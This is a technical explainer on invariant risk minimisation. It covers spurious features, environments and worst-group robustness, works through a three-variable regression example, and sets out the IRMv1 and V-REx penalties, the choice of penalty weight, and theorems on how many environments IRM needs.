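# Invariant risk minimisation: how it works, and why it can fail with many environments or groups

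## Why models fail on new data, and what environments are

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they rely on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to address a common problem in which models perform well on data that resemble their training set but badly when conditions change.

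Most models come out of some form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong each prediction is, and the risk of a model is its expected loss over the distribution that produces the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so training minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

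Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* treats empirical risk minimisation as one of two general principles for estimating a function from data. It works well as long as future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on examples from a different distribution.

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from the 2019 paper. A neural network is trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label changes from one setting to another. The animal's shape is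 an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every setting. ERM does not favour the shape, because it minimises only the training loss, and using the background lowers that loss.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran real photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. They then trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19% of animals wrong at those locations on other days, and 41% wrong at nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so that probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate still more than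 doubled at new locations, so scenery is evidently only part of what changes.

Larger models and data sets have not removed the problem. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are widely used models trained to match images with text. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested both, without further training, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The models distinguished waterbirds from landbirds with average accuracies of 74.5% and 72.4%, but on the worst combination of bird and background their accuracy was about 51%, little better than guessing. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP models trained on a single type of image, such as natural photographs, generalised to other types about as poorly as older models trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection. Much of the apparent robustness of web-scale models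 therefore seems to come from training on nearly every type of image. Such failures are more serious in medicine, where *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that relies on metal tokens in the X-ray instead of signs of disease.

### What shuffling destroys

A training method needs some evidence to identify the shortcut and drop it. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this evidence is often available at the start, but that standard practice discards it.

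Suppose the cow pictures come from two countries, and 80% of those from the first show green pasture, compared with 90% from the second. This small difference shows that the link between cows and green varies with circumstances, while the cows themselves look the same in both countries. If we pool equal numbers of pictures from each country and shuffle them, 85% of the pool shows green pasture, and so does any random half of it, apart from sampling noise, so the background now looks as stable as the cows' horns.

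Machine learning researchers routinely shuffle data to make the training set and the test set alike. For example, MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was built from NIST data that came from different writers under different conditions. Its makers mixed the data so that the training and test sets held similar blends of writers. This mixing makes the test fair if future data resemble past data, but it also erases the record of what changed from writer to writer.

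The alternative is to keep the sources apart. An environment $e$ is a labelled subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. Each environment has its own distribution over inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$, and a model $f$ has its own risk in each:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

The aim is a low risk in the worst environment,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

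where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and also every related one that the model might meet, including purely hypothetical ones. Something has to stay fixed across this set or no method could succeed. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change that leaves the average relation between the label and its direct causes intact and keeps the noise in the label within bounds.

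A small example from their paper shows how far apart the two goals can lie. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the outcome $Y$, and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The two training environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The weight on $X_2$ is therefore 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and pooling equal amounts of data gives 0.94. ERM relies almost entirely on $X_2$, because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and equals $Y$ plus a little noise. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the pooled model's predictions miss by more than 900,000. A regression on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in every environment. Its mean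 squared error in training is 10 or 20, compared with less than 1 for the pooled model, but it is the only rule whose worst-case risk stays finite. An invariant predictor can thus be much less accurate in environments like the training ones, and whether the trade is worth making depends on how much future environments differ from them.

Not every way of splitting a data set produces useful environments. Two random halves follow the same distribution, so they carry no information about change. Splitting on an arbitrary variable produces differences, but it may also alter the relation that should stay fixed. If 85% of the cow photos from each country had been taken on grass, the background would have looked like an invariant feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant whenever the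 environments don't vary the right nuisance factors.

### New groups and worst groups

Causality researchers use the word "environment" where benchmark papers use "domain", and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) treats the two as synonyms. "Group" is common for subsets that arise naturally in the data, such as the users of a website. Domain adaptation is a neighbouring field with an easier problem, because its methods can use unlabelled data from the place where the model will be deployed. In domain generalisation, no data from that place are available during training.

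People often confuse two tasks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with natural shifts, separates them by describing all data as a mixture of domains, $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, whose weights $q_d$ differ between training and test.

In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training. For example, a model might learn to spot tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and then be tested on slides from a hospital it has never seen. Researchers usually score the model by its average error on the new data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain is present in training, perhaps as a small minority, and researchers usually score the model by its error on the domain where it does worst. In one WILDS data set, the task is to classify land use from satellite images. A standard model reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although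 it had trained on images from both. Some problems combine the two settings. For example, the satellite task also tests models on images from later years than those in training.

These tasks can reward different methods. A model may do well on every known hospital and still fail at the next one, while a model that transfers well on average may perform poorly on a minority group. The goal $R^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ combines elements of both tasks, since it measures the worst case over environments that include unseen ones. It is stricter than what most benchmarks measure. An average over new groups can hide a severe failure in one of them, and it can also give a lower score to a model that gave up accuracy to avoid such a failure.

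### Three earlier approaches

The idea of using invariance across environments comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a property of direct causes: the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than the outcome. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to look for causes. For every subset of the candidate variables, it tests whether the regression of the outcome on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual noise in every environment. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the assumptions hold and the tests have error rate $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every variable it returns is a true cause.

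The method achieves its strong guarantee by being cautious, and with only one environment it returns nothing. It is also hard to apply to images, because a single pixel is not a plausible cause of the label and the number of subsets doubles with each extra variable. Even 20 variables give more than a million subsets. In the regression example above, even the correct subset would fail the test, because the noise in $Y$ differs between environments.

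Feature-distribution matching works on learned features instead of given variables. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained networks to produce features that predict the label but do not reveal which domain an example came from. They designed the method for domain adaptation, with labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another. It requires each feature value to occur equally often in both domains, but does not constrain what that value implies for the label. This can reduce accuracy when label frequencies differ. Suppose half the examples are positive in one environment and nine tenths in another. Matched features force the classifier to answer "positive" equally often in both. If it answers correctly in the first environment, it answers "positive" half the time in the second, so it can be right on at most 60% of examples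 there. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who devised the case, give the ceiling as 20%, apparently by mistake.) A model trained on the first environment alone would have worked well in the second.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the average in ERM to a maximum over the known groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))]$$

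Here $\hat P_g$ is the training data from group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to study it. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ERM network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Group DRO on its own raised the worst-group score to 76.9% on Waterbirds but made no difference on a data set of celebrity faces, where both methods scored 41.1%. A large network can fit every training example, and once all the losses are near zero, minimising the largest one changes the network little. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights prevented a perfect fit. With that penalty, Group DRO scored 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and ERM scored 21.3%.

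That is a success at protecting known groups, but it does not extend to unseen groups in the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, minimising the worst training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. In the regression example, minimising any such average gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95, so the robust model fails along with the ordinary one when $X_2$ stops tracking the target. IRM instead requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment.

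### The puzzle of many environments

This suggests that more environments should be better. Peters and colleagues showed that adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes their method could identify with unlimited data. The main theorem in the 2019 paper requires more environments as the model's representation gets larger, although Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in practice. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the condition of "sufficient and diverse training domains" impractical.

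Yet IRM has mostly given disappointing results on data sets with many groups. In a controlled test, *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) took a 50,000-image task with two environments, on which IRM is known to work, and divided the same images among more and more environments. With 1,024 environments, IRM's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

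Peters and colleagues had anticipated a version of this problem, describing the choice of whether to merge environments as "a trade-off between identifiability and statistical power". Merging environments removes a contrast between them but leaves more data for each remaining comparison. One of their tests also divides its error rate by the number of environments, so at the 5% level, the p-value needed to reject a subset falls from 0.025 with two environments to 0.0005 with a hundred.

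A count of groups therefore conflates the number of different conditions the data cover with the amount of data from each. Lin and colleagues raised the number of environments without adding any new conditions, which left about 49 images in each environment. The amount of data per group also varies widely in natural data sets. The tumour data in WILDS come from 5 hospitals, with an average of about 91,000 image patches per hospital. Its molecule data span 120,084 structural families, with an average of fewer than four molecules per family.

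## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. In an image network, $\Phi$ might be every layer except the last, and $w$ the last layer. $w$ is called a classifier even when the task is regression.

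### One classifier for every environment

IRM is a constrained optimisation problem over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$:

$$\text{choose } \Phi \text{ and } w \text{ to minimise } \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } w' \text{ and every } e$$

The sum on the left is what ordinary training minimises, and invariant risk minimisation adds the constraint on the right. A representation satisfies the constraint only if the same classifier, applied on top of it, performs best in each environment taken separately.

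This requires the features to have a stable relation to the label. Suppose the loss is squared error. Among all examples whose features take the value $h$, the best single prediction is their average label, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h]$. A classifier gives only one answer for $h$, so it can be optimal in two environments only if that average is the same in both. Conversely, if the average for each $h$ is the same in every environment, the classifier that outputs it is optimal in all of them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof and extend it to the logistic loss, where the best output is the log-odds of the label.

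The cow pictures illustrate the constraint. Suppose each country supplies equal numbers of cows and camels. In the first country, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on green. In the second, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels do. An animal on a green background is then a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No classifier that uses only the background can be optimal in both, so the constraint rules out that representation.

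The constraint requires only that the average label for a given feature value match across environments, so the amount of noise around that average may differ. Invariant causal prediction does not allow this difference, which is why it rejected even the correct variable in the regression example. The constraint also does not restrict feature values that occur in only one environment. Nor does it guarantee useful features, since a representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies it whenever the average label is the same in every environment. The loss term is therefore needed to select a good predictor from the invariant ones.

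Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), gives a simple bound that connects invariance to performance on new data. Suppose the label probabilities, given the features, differ by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance) between any two environments, that no loss exceeds $C$, and that the expected training loss is at most $\varepsilon$ at every feature value. Then the expected loss in any environment is at most $\varepsilon + C\delta$. The first condition covers all environments, including unseen ones, but we can only check it on the environments in the training data.

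### The three-variable example in full

The regression example from the last section is small enough to solve by hand. $Y$ is its cause $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. $X_1$ and the two noise terms are independent, so their variances add. The variance is therefore $\sigma^2$ for $X_1$, $2\sigma^2$ for $Y$ and $2\sigma^2+1$ for $X_2$. The covariance of $X_1$ with both $Y$ and $X_2$ is $\sigma^2$, and the covariance of $X_2$ with $Y$ is $2\sigma^2$.

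A least-squares regression on one variable has the coefficient covariance over variance. For $X_1$ that is $\sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$. For $X_2$ it is $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$. With both variables, the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ solve two equations:

$$\sigma^2\alpha_1 + \sigma^2\alpha_2 = \sigma^2, \qquad \sigma^2\alpha_1 + (2\sigma^2+1)\,\alpha_2 = 2\sigma^2$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $\alpha_2 = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, and then $\alpha_1 = 1/(\sigma^2+1)$.

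| Regression of $Y$ on | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone keeps the same coefficient. The others change slightly. In the regression on $X_2$ alone, for example, the coefficient changes by about 0.02 when the noise variance doubles. IRM has to detect a change of that size even though using $X_2$ gives a much lower training error.

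### From the constraint to a penalty

Nobody can solve the constrained problem directly for a neural network. Each constraint contains its own minimisation, so for every candidate representation one would have to train the best classifier in every environment, then work out how those classifiers would change if the representation changed slightly. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this in a few steps.

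They start by replacing the constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty $\mathbb{D}$ counts relative to the ordinary loss. $\mathbb{D}$ should be smooth in both $w$ and $\Phi$ for training by gradient descent.

An obvious candidate is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier. If $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error, the best classifier in environment $e$ has a closed form,

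$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big],$$

and the penalty would be $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. The example shows what goes wrong. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the shortcut gets through, and let $w = (1,0)$. The right answer is $c=0$. But as long as $c$ is not exactly zero, the best classifier can undo the shrinkage by giving the second feature a huge weight, $\sigma^2/(c(\sigma^2+1))$. With $\sigma^2=10$, the squared distance is 1.65 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and 8,265 at $c=0.01$. At $c=0$ it suddenly drops to zero. Gradient descent would never find that isolated point, because every step towards it raises the penalty. In the other direction the penalty keeps falling as $c$ grows. (Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero. With these variances it levels off at 0.83 and 0.91.)

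The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. The best classifier also satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, which contain no inverse, so the penalty can measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \big\|^2$$

The penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example, it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which is $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. Both functions are smooth and have their minimum at $c=0$, as they should.

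Training could still shrink the penalty $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ without making the model any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ to a quarter of its value, and repeating this brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Fixing $w$ at some non-zero value and training only $\Phi$ prevents this. The model loses no expressive power, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change that $w$ would have made.

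Setting $w$ to $(1,0,\dots,0)$ is as good as any other choice, and it means that only the first feature affects the prediction. $\Phi$ can therefore output a single number, which is already the prediction, with $w$ fixed at the scalar 1. The classifier $w$ then serves only to test whether multiplying all the predictions by some number other than 1 would lower the loss in a given environment.

For linear models with convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this test is enough. Write the whole predictor as a vector $v$. It splits into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

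$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes as $v$ is scaled up. Kamath and colleagues show that, for squared and logistic loss, testing with a scalar classifier allows exactly the same predictors as testing with a linear classifier of any dimension, even when the representation is nonlinear. Any predictor that satisfies the original constraint also passes the scalar test. If multiplying its output by some number lowered the risk in one environment, multiplying its classifier by that number would do the same, so the classifier would not have been optimal there. However, some predictors can pass the scalar test without being invariant.

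The last step is to write the penalty for losses other than squared error. Up to a constant factor, the scalar version of $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. That gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

If the model has several outputs, as in multiclass classification, $w$ multiplies all of them and so scales the model's overall confidence. The penalty is zero when neither more nor less confidence would lower the loss in any environment. A zero derivative guarantees an optimum only if the loss is convex in $w$. Arjovsky notes that convexity holds for linear classifiers with squared error or cross-entropy, but generally not for nonlinear ones, which makes the method hard to extend to a more expressive $w$.

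### The penalty by hand

With squared error, the derivative in one environment is

$$2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big).$$

For the invariant predictor $\Phi = X_1$, both expectations equal $\sigma^2$, so the derivative and the penalty are zero in both environments, whatever the noise.

For $\Phi = X_2$, the expectations are $2\sigma^2+1$ and $2\sigma^2$, so the derivative is 2 and the penalty is 4 in each environment. Part of this penalty comes from scale, because shrinking $X_2$ slightly would improve the fit in both. A more informative example is the predictor that ERM learns from equal amounts of data from the two environments, $0.0625X_1 + 0.9375X_2$. Its derivative is $+0.59$ where $\sigma^2=10$ and $-0.59$ where $\sigma^2=20$, so a smaller multiple of it would fit better in the first environment and a larger one in the second. The two derivatives cancel when the data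 are pooled, so ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. The penalty squares each derivative before adding them, which gives 0.69.

| Predictor | Mean squared error ($\sigma^2=10$, $\sigma^2=20$) | Derivative at $w=1$ | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 10, 20 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $0.0625X_1+0.9375X_2$ (ERM) | 0.92, 0.96 | $+0.59$, $-0.59$ | 0.69 |
| $X_2$ | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 20, 40 | 0, 0 | 0 |

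The last row shows that a useless model can also have no penalty. This model always predicts zero, and multiplying its prediction by any number still gives zero. It scores worse than the model that uses $X_1$ only because its error is twice as large.

Are there other predictors with no penalty? For a general linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, half the derivative is

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2.$$

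Setting this to zero for a single value of $\sigma^2$ gives an ellipse of solutions in the plane of $a$ and $b$. That ellipse includes the environment's own least-squares fit, so with one environment IRM returns the ERM solution. With two values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. In this example, two environments are therefore enough to rule out every predictor except $X_1$ and the zero predictor, provided the expectations are exact.

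In higher dimensions the ellipses become ellipsoids, and their intersection can consist of several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The optimisation problem is not convex, and the solution that training reaches can depend on the starting point.

### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Real training uses neither exact expectations nor the full data set. At each step the algorithm draws a mini-batch, a small random sample, and estimates gradients from it. For the ordinary loss this is harmless, because the estimates are right on average. The square of an estimate is not. If $\hat g$ is the derivative measured on a batch and $g$ its true value, then

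$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g),$$

so noise always inflates the penalty. The amount depends on the predictor, and the inflation can reverse the ranking. In the example, with batches of 100 from each environment, the squared batch derivatives average 20 in total for $X_1$ and about 2.9 for the ERM predictor. The true values are 0 and 0.69. The invariant predictor looks about seven times worse than the shortcut merely because it leaves more noise unexplained.

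Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two separate mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1\,\hat g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\;\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2] = g^2$$

Their sample code shuffles the examples from one environment, averages the derivative separately over the even-numbered and odd-numbered examples, and multiplies the two averages. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026), a physics paper, also multiplies gradients from disjoint parts of a batch to remove the same bias.

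An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. The product can be negative even though the square it estimates cannot, and clamping it at zero to stabilise training brings back some of the bias. The noise also grows as batches shrink, which is a serious problem when each group has only a few examples.

### Equal losses instead of equal classifiers

V-REx is an invariance penalty that does without derivatives. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines it for $m$ environments as

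$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\Phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\Phi),\dots,R^m(\Phi)\big),$$

where $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$. At $\beta=0$ this is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the losses must become equal. Since the quickest way to equalise losses may be to raise the lowest one, V-REx can make a model worse in its best environment on purpose.

A shortcut often shows up as unequal losses. If the background predicts "cow" better in one country than in the other, a model that relies on it will do better there. But losses can also differ because one environment is simply noisier, and then the two criteria part ways. For $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the example, the mean squared error is

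$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + b^2.$$

This is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the square bracket is zero, which requires $b=1$ and $a=0$. Requiring strictly equal losses therefore selects $X_2$, the shortcut, whose error is 1 in both environments, and rules out $X_1$, whose errors are 10 and 20. IRM instead selects $X_1$, because the best way to use it is the same in both environments, even though it works less well in one of them.

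*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* contains a similar calculation and the reverse case, in which only the noise in $X_2$ varies. The losses are then equal only if the coefficient of $X_2$ is zero, so V-REx recovers the cause. Simulations with more variables gave consistent results. In one set-up where the noise in the label varied, the mean squared error of the weights on the non-causal variables was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM.

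V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The full input is then an invariant representation, so the IRM constraint excludes nothing and IRM offers no gain over ERM. V-REx can still help, because it penalises differences in loss between environments, and a model that neglects a rare kind of input will have a higher loss wherever that kind is common. However, V-REx does not distinguish a loss that is high because the model has learned too little from one that is high because the labels are noisy. If the cause is noise, it may produce a model whose predictions are equally bad in every environment.

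### The penalty weight

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy in the training environments and invariance across them. At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is ERM. As $\lambda$ tends to infinity, IRMv1 approaches a hard constraint that requires the scalar 1 to be optimal in every environment.

IRMv1 can approach the invariant solution slowly as $\lambda$ increases. In the example, with exact expectations, the weight it gives to $X_2$ is about 0.46 at $\lambda=100$, 0.12 at $\lambda=10{,}000$ and 0.026 at $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000$. Close to the invariant solution, the smallest achievable penalty grows only with the fourth power of that weight, so a small remaining weight adds very little penalty but still lowers the training error. Even the model at $\lambda=10{,}000$ would be off by more than 100,000 in an environment that fixes $X_2$ at one million.

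Practitioners have therefore used large values of $\lambda$. The sample code from 2019 multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which amounts to $\lambda=100{,}000$. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) selected $\lambda$ from values between 10,000 and 100,000 for an image task, and applied the large penalty only after 190 training steps. Practitioners delay the penalty because a strong one pushes the network towards a constant output until it has learned some predictive features.

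Raising the penalty weight without limit to enforce a constraint is known to cause problems in optimisation generally. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) points to unstable training and slow convergence, and recommends the augmented Lagrangian method instead. That method adds a second term for each constraint, with a multiplier that builds up for as long as the constraint is violated, so a moderate penalty weight of around 10 is enough.

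With finite data, very large values cause a different problem that better optimisation does not fix. Sampling error makes every relation in the data appear to vary slightly between environments, even the stable ones. In the three-variable example, the two ellipses of zero-penalty predictors only just touch at $X_1$. A small error in either ellipse will usually separate them at that point or make them cross at predictors that use $X_2$.

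Kamath and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a label and two binary cues. The first cue, representing the shape of a digit, differed from the label 25% of the time in each of three environments. The second, representing its colour, differed from the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the three environments. With these exact frequencies, the hard constraint selected a predictor that used only the shape. When they shifted each frequency by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise, it selected the zero predictor instead. IRMv1 behaved almost identically on the two versions while $\lambda$ was small, but above a certain value of $\lambda$ it abruptly switched to predicting zero on the noisy version.

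So $\lambda$ has to be large enough to penalise the shortcut heavily, but small enough that differences due only to noise add little to the objective. The upper limit rises with the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues suggest letting $\lambda$ grow at a suitable rate with the sample size. In 2021 they also wrote that there was no known principled way to choose $\lambda$. The usual procedure is to keep the value that does best on held-out data from the training environments, but this can select the wrong one. In the three-variable example it would select $\lambda=0$, because ERM has by far the lower error in both training environments.

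## Proofs about how many environments the method needs

With unlimited data from every environment, IRM could measure each environment's risk exactly. The number of environments it would then need depends on the assumptions. Proven requirements range from two environments to more environments than there are spurious features, and for some problems no number is enough.

### The 2019 theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their main theorem for linear data. The label depends on hidden variables $Z_1$, and the model sees only $X$, a mixture of $Z_1$ and other hidden variables $Z_2$:

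$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. $Z_2^e$ may be correlated with $Z_1^e$ and $\varepsilon^e$ in any way, so it can include effects of the label. The matrix $S$ must allow some linear map to recover $Z_1$ from $X$. Unlike the earlier theory of invariant causal prediction, the theorem does not need Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

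Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose that one classifier on top of this representation is optimal in every training environment. The theorem guarantees that it is also optimal in every other environment the model allows, provided that more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments lie in "linear general position".

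The core of the proof is short. Let $v^*$ be the predictor that uses only $Z_1$, let $v$ be the predictor that IRM has found, and let $x = v - v^*$ be the difference. Up to a factor of two, the gradient of the squared error at $v$ in environment $e$ is

$$q_e(x) = \mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e].$$

If the classifier is optimal in every environment $e$, the representation must map each vector $q_e(x)$ to zero. A representation of rank $r$ maps only a subspace of dimension $d-r$ to zero, so these vectors must all lie in that subspace. General position means that they span more than $d-r$ dimensions for every non-zero $x$, so $x$ must be $0$, which means that IRM has found $v^*$.

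One can read the formula as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Fitting one vector into the subspace imposes $r$ equations. The unknowns are the $d$ coordinates of $x$ and the $r(d-r)$ numbers that specify the subspace. With $m$ environments, the equations outnumber the unknowns when $mr > d + r(d-r)$, and dividing by $r$ gives the theorem's condition. For $d=20$ and $r=10$, there are 120 unknowns and each environment supplies 10 equations, so more than 12 environments are necessary, meaning at least 13. (The theorem is worded "at least", but the definition of general position it relies on requires "more than".) With the same $d$, a representation of rank 1 would need 40 environments and one of rank 19 would need three.

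Arjovsky and colleagues ran a simulation of this size, with ten causes of the label and ten effects, using three environments. They tried eight versions, some with a hidden variable that influenced everything else and some with scrambled inputs. In all eight, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction did, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. They call their theorem pessimistic for this reason.

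The three-variable example also shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $d=2$ and $r=1$ the theorem requires four environments, yet two were enough to single out $X_1$ and the zero predictor. The environments in that example are never in general position. For $x=(-t,t)$, the vector $q_e(x)$ is $(0,\ \sigma^2(t-1)+t)$, so all the vectors lie on one line however many values $\sigma^2$ takes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such exceptions have measure zero among all possible sets of covariance matrices. But real environments are not random draws from that set and may well differ in only one or two respects.

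### Spurious features that cancel out

The theorem does not cover what happens with too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer that for a model of classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with fixed probabilities, and it generates two sets of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

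The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment. The model's input is $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, from which both sets of features are recoverable in principle.

If $f$ is linear and the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$, every non-trivial solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses no spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects that solution instead. This result is stronger than the 2019 theorem because the threshold is exact. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that the older theorem does not connect the rank $r$ to anything IRM optimises. For images,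 where $d$ is the number of pixels and the useful features are few, the older theorem would require nearly as many environments as pixels.

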